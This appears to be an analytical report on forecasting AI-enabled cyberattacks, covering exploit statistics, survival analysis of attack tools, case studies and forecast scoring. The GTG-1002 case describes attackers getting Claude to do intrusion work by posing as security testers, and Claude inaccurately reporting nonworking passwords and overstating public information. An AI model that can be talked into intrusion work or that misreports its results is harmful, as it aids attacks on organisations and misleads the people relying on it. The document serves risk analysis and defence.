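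Attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, an increase of nearly 40% that Woollacott calls marginal. At 11 a month, the total for a full year would be about 132. The record is 100, set in 2023, according to IT Pro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year*. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available, so its totals can include flaws that the maker already knew about.

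Without the zero-days, Google's totals come to about 2.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 7 a month in 2026. These are n-days, flaws that attackers exploit after a patch is out. Google thinks it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to study patches and published code, as exploit_agent was built to do, but the totals don't show how many of the attacks involved AI.

Attackers also had more flaws worth exploiting, as disclosures of those that Google rates as high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Researchers' AI tools may be contributing to this rise, since half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. An AI research agent called Hacktron found one flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within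 a week.

### AI-written exploits that don't work

A published exploit is weaker evidence of a coming attack if nobody has checked that it works. Even the zero-day exploit that criminals planned to use in May 2026 may have been faulty. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls it a working exploit but reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use. The errors could have been in the exploit or in how the criminals set up their campaign. Either way, they may also explain why there are no known victims, which makes it less certain that Google's intervention prevented a large attack.

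One case can't show how many AI-written exploits fail, but publishing many broken ones would lower the share of flaws with public code that attackers exploit. In Cyentia's data, 65 of every 1,000 flaws had public code, and attackers exploited 13 of those. Suppose people used AI to publish useless exploits for another 52 flaws that nobody attacks. Attackers would then have exploited 13 of 117, and the rate would fall from 20% to 11%. The likelihood ratio would halve, although the danger from working exploits would be the same.

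AI could also have the opposite effect if attackers use it to repair broken code. BlueKeep's public exploit often crashed its targets, and a skilled attacker with a good coding model might now fix such a problem sooner. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing each new exploit on an isolated machine and calculating the rates only for exploits that work.

### Tools that nobody has used yet

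Censoring affects all of these rates, because a flaw not exploited by the end of a study may still be exploited later. Survival analysis, usually the Kaplan–Meier estimate, accounts for this by including each flaw for as long as it was observed.

Suppose researchers find ten unused attack tools at different times and watch each one until somebody uses it or the study ends. All the numbers here are invented.

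| Tool | Months watched | Outcome | Tools still being watched | Estimated share unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Used | 10 | 90% |
| B | 2 | Used | 9 | 80% |
| C | 3 | Not used by end of study | 8 | 80% |
| D | 4 | Not used by end of study | 7 | 80% |
| E | 5 | Not used by end of study | 6 | 80% |
| F | 6 | Used | 5 | 64% |
| G | 9 | Used | 4 | 48% |
| H | 12 | Not used by end of study | 3 | 48% |
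| I | 18 | Not used by end of study | 2 | 48% |
| J | 24 | Not used by end of study | 1 | 48% |

The fourth column counts the tools that researchers were still watching just before each outcome. The estimated share of tools still unused changes only when attackers use one. In month 6, they used one of the five tools still under observation, so the share fell by a fifth, from 80% to 64%. In month 9, they used one of the remaining four, so it fell by a quarter, to 48%. A graph of these shares against time is called a survival curve.

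The estimated chance that attackers use a tool within nine months is therefore 52%. Dividing the four used tools by ten gives 40%, which is too low because it treats C, D and E as if researchers had watched them for the full nine months. Looking only at the four used tools would give an average delay of 4.5 months but would not show that most of the tools went unused.

The curve stays flat after month 9. Perhaps H, I and J are tools that nobody will ever use, such as university prototypes, but three tools are too few to tell. With only ten tools, the 52% estimate is also very uncertain.

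The method also assumes that the tools researchers stopped watching were as likely to be used later as those they kept watching. This is reasonable if they stopped because the study ended, but not if defenders disabled C, D and E because they looked the most dangerous. Researchers who keep such records should therefore note why they stopped watching each tool.

### How long private exploits stay hidden

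*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's 2017 presentation of a study by the research organisation RAND, describes 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016 that their owners kept secret. The exploits came from a private research group, code-named BUSBY, which the study used as a stand-in for a government's hacking programme. The researchers used survival analysis to measure how long the underlying flaws took to become publicly known. They chose the Kaplan–Meier method because many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended.

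A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, but another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The average time to exposure was 6.9 years, estimated by fitting a curve that assumes the same risk of exposure every year. On that curve, the first quarter would have taken almost exactly two years to become public, so early exposure was somewhat faster than the curve predicts.

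Outsiders independently discovered and disclosed only 5.7% of the group's secret flaws in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, though the figure was 40% over the full 14 years. The lack of a public exploit is therefore weak evidence that nobody has one. The group built its exploits in a month or less in more than 70% of cases, so an exploit could stay secret for far longer than it took to build.

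Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits. The results also predate AI models that can find flaws in large numbers. With so many more disclosures each month, secret flaws probably become public sooner now. The study did not track use of the exploits. An owner could have attacked people with one for years while its flaw stayed secret, or never have used it.

### Why an exploit is not a whole attack tool

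Criminals can add a new exploit to an existing operation within days, as they did with Hacking Team's. A new command-and-control framework takes more work to adopt, because its users have to set up servers and learn to run it. A tool like VoidLink would therefore probably take longer to come into use than an exploit does.

Exploits also lose value as people install patches, which gives attackers a reason to hurry. No single patch would disable VoidLink, so its owner can wait for a good opportunity. A survival curve for whole tools would probably fall more slowly than one for exploits, and keep falling for longer.

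Attacks with exploits are also easier to see. Once defenders know about a flaw, they can write a signature that detects attempts to exploit it on any network with suitable sensors, but custom malware may have no signature until somebody finds a copy. A study of whole tools would therefore miss more attacks, even if it followed every tool for years.

Cyentia's 3.7% and Unit 42's 3% measure different things. Cyentia's figure is a share of flaws, while Unit 42's is a share of malware files (12 of 405), many of which may have come from researchers.

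Public exploit code is most useful as a comparison for tools anyone can download, such as ARTEX. A tool that only its developer has is more like one of BUSBY's secret exploits, and RAND's data can't show how often or how soon anybody used those.

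## Which signals came before known AI-enabled attacks

Cyentia could count the exploited flaws that had no public exploit code only because it had records of attacks as well as exploits. Researchers likewise have to start from attacks to learn how many involved tools that nobody had found beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers find 100 unused AI-built tools and criminals later use 10 of them, each in one attack. A study of the 100 tools would correctly show that 10% were later used. But if criminals carried out 50 AI-enabled attacks in the same period, the study would miss the 40 that used other tools.

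### Working backward from attacks

Epidemiologists also work backward when they study rare diseases, comparing patients' earlier exposures with those of similar people who stayed healthy. AI-enabled attacks have no such comparison group, because nobody has compiled the months in which a worrying tool appeared and no attack followed. Working backward can show how many attacks a signal preceded, but not its likelihood ratio (how much more often it appears before an attack than when no attack follows).

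The known attacks also include only those that somebody noticed, recognised as involving AI and decided to publish. An attacker who runs a downloaded model and deletes the comments from the code it writes may be recorded as someone who didn't use AI. Disclosures also come in bursts. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, attaches one group label to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and 37 to the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Harder searching or fuller reporting may explain part of that increase.

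Studying well-known attacks creates another bias, because many are famous for being the first of their kind. Such attacks have few precedents by definition, so earlier finds will look rare. The bias reverses once researchers have published hundreds of AI-built tools. Almost any new attack will then resemble one of them, so finds will seem to come before nearly every attack.

The results depend on what counts as "similar". A strict rule would require the earlier tool and the attack to use AI for the same purpose. Lead time should run from the day the signal became public to the first known day of the attack, because defenders can't act on a signal they haven't heard about.

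### LAMEHUG came before the finds

On July 10, 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government officials, according to The Hacker News (2025). The senders had taken over real accounts and posed as ministry officials. The emails delivered LAMEHUG, the program Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. CERT-UA published its findings on July 17, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian state group also known as Sofacy.

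The LAMEHUG malware got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, a model hosted on Hugging Face, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). People chose the targets and wrote the emails.

No earlier find of a similar tool gave warning of the LAMEHUG attack. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) describes the malware as the first known to query language models as part of an attack. ESET announced PromptLock, a harmless university prototype that worked in much the same way, about seven weeks after the Ukrainian emails.

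Securitricks' *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025) describes several variants that send out stolen data in different ways, and says that the attack looked like a proof-of-concept exploration. If so, a state group was testing its idea on real officials, which leaves outsiders little chance of finding such a tool before it is used.

Laboratory tests were not much help either. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. LAMEHUG, which followed three months later, needed only short, ordinary commands, so expert-level success was the wrong threshold for predicting it.

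### The espionage campaign that ran on Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding assistant, Claude Code, to break into organisations. The company called the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

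The attackers had built a framework that divided each operation into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude. They told the model that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

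Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its output. This hindered them but evidently did not stop all the break-ins.

Searches for new malware would probably have missed the preparations, because the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools. Its own software mostly connected those tools to Claude, and Anthropic does not name any published AI framework that this software was built on. The unusual activity was in the group's requests to Claude, which only Anthropic could see.

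The closest precedent for the larger campaign was an attack that Anthropic identified in June 2025. The intruder used Claude in what Anthropic called "vibe hacking", with a person directing the work throughout. Anthropic therefore had about three months' notice that attackers were using its model inside victims' networks. The public learned of the case on August 27, less than three weeks before Anthropic detected the larger campaign.

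PromptLock became public in the same week. New York University published its account of the research on August 28. Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform* lists that account under the claim that language models can execute complete ransomware attacks autonomously. ESET's find and the university's demonstration concern the same program, so they count as one signal. PromptLock also only loosely resembled the espionage campaign, which spread across networks and did not demand ransoms.

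The actual lead times may be even shorter, because Anthropic gives the date when it detected the campaign but not when the campaign began. If the group was already at work in August, neither publication came before the campaign.

### A script written for one break-in

The attack that Huntress investigated on June 3, 2026 was much more ordinary. According to Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, the intruder logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials, probably through its remote-access system. Within minutes, the intruder ran the AI-written script to map the network, and about half an hour later installed a legitimate file-transfer program that thieves often use to copy data out.

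The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". Huntress took this as a sign that the attacker had pasted error messages back into a chatbot until the code ran. The script also produced a neatly formatted report of its own results, which an attacker would have little use for. Huntress published its findings on July 8, five weeks after the break-in, according to *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* (Mascellino, 2026).

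The attack counts as AI-enabled, but it might have gone much the same way without AI. AI wrote the tool used in one step, and well-known programs already did the same job. Huntress wrote that AI wasn't "changing the game".

Nobody could have found this script in advance, because it had probably existed for only a short time. But Huntress had seen similar ones. Its *Reflecting on AI in 2025* describes several break-ins from that year in which intruders used scripts that appeared to be AI-written. One script, meant to steal passwords from backup software, failed to run. Another intruder's script for stealing accounting passwords had no working way to send them out. A day later, the same intruder tried a version for a cryptocurrency exchange, but it still searched for accounting data. That intruder's third attempt, aimed at bank customers, worked.

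That intruder was developing the tool on victims' computers, so researchers searching public archives for unfinished tools would probably have found it too late. The useful warning came from earlier, clumsier attacks, at least five months before June 2026. But by then AI-written scripts were so common that one more example would hardly have changed a forecast.

### What came before each attack

The table adds ARTEX to the three attacks. The lead times are approximate.

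| Attack | Similar tool found beforehand | Framework published beforehand | Laboratory test passed beforehand | Similar attack known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, July 10, 2025 | None known | None linked to it | Expert-level tasks, 3 months; far harder than needed | None known |
| Claude espionage campaign, detected mid-September 2025 | PromptLock, 3 weeks; loosely similar | None named by Anthropic | The same program, as a university demonstration | "Vibe hacking", 3 months for Anthropic and under 3 weeks for the public |
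| Network-mapping script, June 3, 2026 | VoidLink, almost 5 months; very different and possibly already used | None linked to it | First simulated network, 2 months; far harder than needed | AI-written scripts in 2025, at least 5 months |
| ARTEX, misused by August 2026 | None; its developer published it | ARTEX itself, 2 months at most | First simulated network, 4 months | Claude campaign, disclosed 9 months earlier |

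None of the first three attacks came after a pre-use find under the strict rule, but two did under a loose one. Three cases are too few to show that finds usually come too late. Even if half of all AI-enabled attacks had a close find beforehand, there would be about a 12% chance of three in a row without one.

### Laboratory tests as a rival signal

Laboratory tests can measure what a model can do before anyone builds or leaks an attack tool. AISI runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps from scouting to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

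In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI had given the model access to the test network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders, little of the protective software that real companies use, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one.

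Models improved quickly after that. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the simulation. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's test ranges. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the new version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system that no earlier model had beaten.

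AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, and published the test results on December 1. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with a design that had been reviewed for security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

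AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

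Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence about this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate there were below about 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. The results are weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 attempts were made on the same network and benefited from the same error.

In September, another evaluator, Irregular, had reached a less alarming conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The results may differ because Irregular and AISI mean different things by a hardened network, and AISI's setup error may also have contributed. Either way, a model's failure in one laboratory is poor evidence that it would fail everywhere.

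Irregular also tested evasion, the ability to avoid notice. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although the two models differed enormously on Zero Energy. Attackers need evasion much more against an alert security team than on AISI's unmonitored networks, so the range results probably overstate how quickly the danger to well-defended companies grew.

Some of what models do on a cyber range clearly works outside it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

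AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer" than it did, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). The first success on a small, weak network came less than eight months before a perfect score on the hardest one.

### How long until anyone can run such a model

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer can't recall it. Defenders may therefore have time to prepare between a closed model's success and the release of an equally capable open-weight model.

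The research group Epoch AI estimated this delay in October 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Other groups used different tests and got similar answers:

- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
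- Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, as The Decoder reports.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks that each require one skill, and one from almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. AISI considered the simulated-network comparison weaker because it used only a few networks, but it involved long attacks, which are closer to what a criminal would want a model to do.

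The lag can be used to estimate roughly when an open-weight model will match a closed model's laboratory result. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so a lag of six to seven months pointed to an open-weight model of similar ability in October or November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) provides a check on this estimate. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new ranges, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, so the lag to the release of the weights was five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

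Both estimates compare models' release dates, so the count should start when a model appears, not when someone publishes a test of it. Irregular was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September. Adding six to seven months gives March or April 2027 for an open-weight model of similar ability. Starting from AISI's announcement in December would give June or July, and a company that planned around those dates could be three months late. Even the earlier dates are uncertain, because a lag in average scores doesn't show when a model will be able to break into a particular network.

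Attackers don't always have to wait for open weights. GTG-1002 deceived a closed model, and others buy access through illegal resellers. Against these attackers, defenders have less time than the lag suggests. The lag better predicts when attackers can work without any company watching and when attacks become cheap. AISI calculated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable.

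### The earliest and the most specific signals

Laboratory tests gave the earliest warning of a general rise in attacks. In June 2026, two months after the first success on AISI's range, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. The warning looked premature for a while. On September 22, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still reported no matching rise in exploitation.

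Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The rise therefore began about five months after AISI's first result and three months after the Five Eyes warning. It became public only in late November, so someone who judged the June warning in early November would probably have considered it wrong.

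The NCSC gave the most capable models a smaller role in its explanation. It blamed widely available attack frameworks, mainly ARTEX, combined with cheap open models or resold access to closed ones, and said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. If the NCSC is right, the publication of ARTEX in July explains the timing better than the April test does, although a single rise isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

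Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that AI's cyber risks began to materialise with a wave of critical flaw disclosures in October. A forecaster who measured from the same April test to those disclosures, rather than to an attack, would get a different lead time.

The most specific public signal was the release of ARTEX, which let defenders study the program and learn to recognise its consoles. But they had little time to do this before its first known misuse. The release of a framework also would not have warned anyone about LAMEHUG, GTG-1002's private system or a script written for one break-in.

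Some laboratory tests are almost as specific. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 29, 2026, in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. The test became public 18 days before Google described exploit_agent, which also turns patches into exploits. But exploit_agent's operators already had victims by then and may well have started before the test.

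AI companies' logs could have given the most specific warning, because Anthropic could see what attackers asked Claude to do. But Anthropic's logs would not have shown LAMEHUG's requests, which went to a different model on another company's service.

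## Turning a found tool into a probability

Governments, forecasting platforms and research groups have published forecasts of AI-enabled attacks. Some mention attack tools that researchers found before use, but they don't convert those finds into probabilities.

### Official forecasts in words

*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025 by the NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, uses terms such as "highly likely" that each stand for a range of probabilities. The agency said AI would "almost certainly" make intrusions more frequent. It thought it highly likely that AI would do this by improving existing methods, without creating new ones.

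Both forecasts have held up so far. In November 2026, the agency saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which exploited familiar weaknesses. But the first forecast gives no size for the increase, so even a small rise would have confirmed it.

The NCSC also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". In November 2026, Google reported that the operators of exploit_agent had automated both finding flaws and breaking in. Whether this counts against the forecast depends on what "end-to-end" and "advanced" mean, since people may have handled the later steps. It's also unclear whether "to 2027" includes 2027 itself. Even one such attack wouldn't show that the agency was badly calibrated, because events judged unlikely should sometimes happen.

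A newer forecast is more specific. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the agency considers it highly likely that critical national infrastructure will suffer a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware by 2028. It includes a method, a kind of target and a date, but leaves unclear whether a blocked attack would count. ABC News' headline, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), omits the uncertainty.

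The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, mostly assesses what has already happened. According to its chapter on cyberattacks, AI was making attacks faster and larger, but it was unknown whether AI was also making them more frequent, because better detection could also explain a rise in detected attacks. Nobody had yet reported an AI system carrying out a whole attack in the real world. The chapter's evidence of what AI can do includes experimental malware that calls an AI model, but the chapter gives no probability that anyone will use such malware.

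### Forecasts in numbers

Forecasting platforms ask people for probabilities and later record what happened. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked whether an AI-enabled attack by a state would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 1, 2026. The final forecast from 67 people was 4%, and the answer was no.

The question had unusually detailed rules. An outage of at least two hours or losses of more than $1 million counted as disruption. Blocked attacks and precautionary shutdowns did not count. However, an attack could qualify as AI-enabled simply because credible reports described it that way, so a security company's choice of words could have decided the outcome.

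RAND also settled the question too soon, on the day it closed, when companies often take months to disclose an attack. Anthropic detected the Claude espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it in November. If a similar campaign had disrupted a power company in June 2026, the question would probably still have resolved as no.

Two users of the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion before 2025. The community put the chance at about 1%, and no such disaster happened. The method of combining forecasts can matter a lot. On the same pair's question about a theft of more than $10 million of intellectual property, the median forecast was 5% but the mean was 10.1%, because a few people gave much higher probabilities than the rest.

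Two correct "no" answers are weak evidence that the forecasters were well calibrated. If events forecast at 4% happen 4% of the time, a platform would need 25 such questions to expect one "yes".

Some forecasting questions attract too few people to be useful. When Metaculus (2025) asked whether generative AI would play a major part in a large-scale cyberattack by the end of 2025, the forecast of 19% came from only three people. The term "large-scale" is also vague. People could reasonably disagree about whether it covers the Claude campaign, which had roughly 30 targets but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

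Experts can also forecast total damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they predicted that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. Losses reported to the FBI more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion, so a 52% rise could be hard to distinguish from growth with other causes. Nobody can check the difference directly, because only one of the two scenarios can happen.

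### Models built from expert estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine risk models developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Each model covers one kind of attack and multiplies the number of attackers by how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

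Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage more than doubles to $24 million, because the two fairly modest increases multiply.

Murray and colleagues estimated the risk without AI from threat intelligence and past cases. They then asked experts how much each quantity in the estimate would change if an AI model reached a certain score on tests of hacking ability. Nine security experts answered for one of the nine risk models, and language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale. In seven of the risk models, the AI available at the time increased the estimated risk. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

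The listed inputs do not include tools found before use, although such finds could help. The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities of success. A record of who was building attack tools, and how many of those people went on to attack anyone, would bear directly on the quantities the experts found hardest to estimate.

The models are Bayesian networks, sets of linked probabilities in which evidence about one quantity changes the estimates of others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends such networks for decisions under uncertainty. The discovery of a tool before its use could easily be added to one, but somebody would first have to measure how often such discoveries lead to attacks.

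### The Brier score

The Brier score is a standard way to grade probabilities:

**Brier score = the average of (forecast − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose one analyst gives a found tool a 40% chance of being used and another gives it 5%. If nobody uses it, the first gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the second 0.0025, where lower is better. If somebody does, the first gets 0.36 and the second about 0.90. The second analyst will probably score better on any single tool, even if 40% is the correct probability. But if attackers use 40 out of 100 such tools, the first analyst averages 0.24 and the second 0.36. In the long run, forecasters get the best score by stating the probability they believe.

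Intelligence analysts have done well by this measure. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%.

The average score depends on how unpredictable the events were, and on the discrimination and calibration of the forecasts. Unpredictability is measured by the score for giving the overall frequency as the answer every time, which was 0.240. Good discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, improved the score by 0.182, and imperfect calibration made it worse by 0.016.

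The analysts were mostly underconfident. Events that they called 75% likely happened more often than that. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme, such as changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%, would have corrected much of this and cut the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They warn other organisations not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts first. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

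These results may not carry over to attack tools. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240 on the Canadian analysts' events, which means the events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time. If attackers use only 3% of found tools, always answering 3% will score 0.029, which beats the Canadian average without distinguishing any tool from any other. Forecasts about found tools therefore show skill only if they score better than always giving the base rate for those tools.

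### Writing a forecast that can be scored

About 20% of the numerical forecasts in the 2014 study had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analyst had not defined the event clearly enough. A forecast about a found tool needs to specify which tool, what counts as use, who has to confirm it, and by when. For CLOSEDQUORUM, the AI-driven implant that Cisco Talos found, it might read:

> Between January 1 and June 30, 2027, somebody will run CLOSEDQUORUM, or a program that shares most of its distinctive code, on a computer without the owner's permission. A security company or government agency that has examined the computer or its logs will confirm this publicly by December 31, 2027.

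The reference to shared code matters because a working copy would have a different fingerprint from the one Talos found. "Without the owner's permission" excludes red teams and people testing the program on their own machines. A file that antivirus software blocks before it runs doesn't count. A separate forecast that includes blocked attempts would better suit readers who mainly want to know whether criminals will try to use the program.

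The forecast also has separate deadlines for the attack and its confirmation. This avoids the problem with RAND's question, though some attacks will still be discovered too late.

Attacks that defenders stop are harder to score. The OECD's AI incident monitor covers the exploit that criminals planned to use in May 2026 in its entry *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt*. The entry describes the attack as averted but still labels the case an "incident", treating the attempt as the harmful event. But Google's account mentions a plan and no victims. The same monitor calls PromptLock a "hazard", its term for harm that is credible but hasn't happened.

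An AI system writes these explanations, and they don't represent the OECD's official views, according to the site. News coverage of predictions also gets the "hazard" label, as in OECD's *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025), so a count of hazards would include predictions as well as attack tools.

A forecast can score well or badly depending on whether a planned attack counts as an incident. Suppose someone had given the May exploit a 30% chance of causing an incident by the end of June. The forecast would score 0.49 if the planned attack counted and 0.09 if it didn't (lower is better). It's better to record separately whether there was a plan, whether anyone used the exploit, and whether defenders intervened.

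### A worked example

Suppose researchers find an AI-built implant on an open server. They can see that its author is still adding features and that several control servers are running. An analyst wants the probability that someone will use it against a real victim within a year of the find. Using Bayes' rule in its odds form, the calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Assumption | Odds of use | Probability |
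|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | Attackers use 3% of such tools within a year | 3 to 97 | 3% |
| Live development and running servers | This evidence is 20 times as common for tools that get used | 60 to 97 | 38% |
| Six months with no reported victim | Half of the tools used within the year would have a publicly known victim by then | 30 to 97 | 24% |

All three assumptions could be wrong. The starting rate comes from Unit 42's study of AI-linked malware. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of 20. It would be correct if, for example, researchers saw live development and running servers for 60% of the tools that attackers later used and for 3% of the others. If the second figure were 12%, the ratio would be 5, and the probability would rise to only 13%, then fall to 7% after six months of silence.

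Multiplying separate ratios for development and servers would probably overstate the evidence, because an author who is still working on a tool needs servers to test it.

The lack of reported victims has a limited effect because the analyst assumed that half of real use would go unreported for six months. The probability would fall from 38% to about 6% if 90% of the tools used within the year had a known victim by then, but only to about 36% if 10% did.

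These are also probabilities of use, while the forecast is scored on confirmed use. If 80% of uses would be confirmed by the deadline, an analyst who sees a 38% chance of use should forecast a 31% chance of confirmed use by then.

### Why the 3% start is doubtful

Unit 42's 3% is a share of files seen on one company's customers' machines, not of tools that researchers followed for a year after finding them. Different corrections to it give very different results:

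| Starting rate | Why it might be right | With a ratio of 5 | With a ratio of 20 | Ratio of 20, then six months of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | FunkSec's eight builds count as one | 6% | 21% | 12% |
| 3% | Unit 42's figure as published | 13% | 38% | 24% |
| 6% | Unit 42 could see only half of all use | 24% | 56% | 39% |
| 11% | 300 of the unseen files came from researchers and testers | 38% | 71% | 55% |

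The 6% row corrects an inconsistency in the worked example. The example's last step assumes that half of real use would go unreported for six months, but its starting figure treats every unseen file as unused. The starting figure should allow for missed attacks too.

The 71% in the bottom row is probably too high. Active control servers are strong evidence largely because researchers' prototypes seldom have them. Once the base rate excludes those prototypes, the likelihood ratio for the servers should be lower, because the ratio and the base rate must describe the same group of tools.

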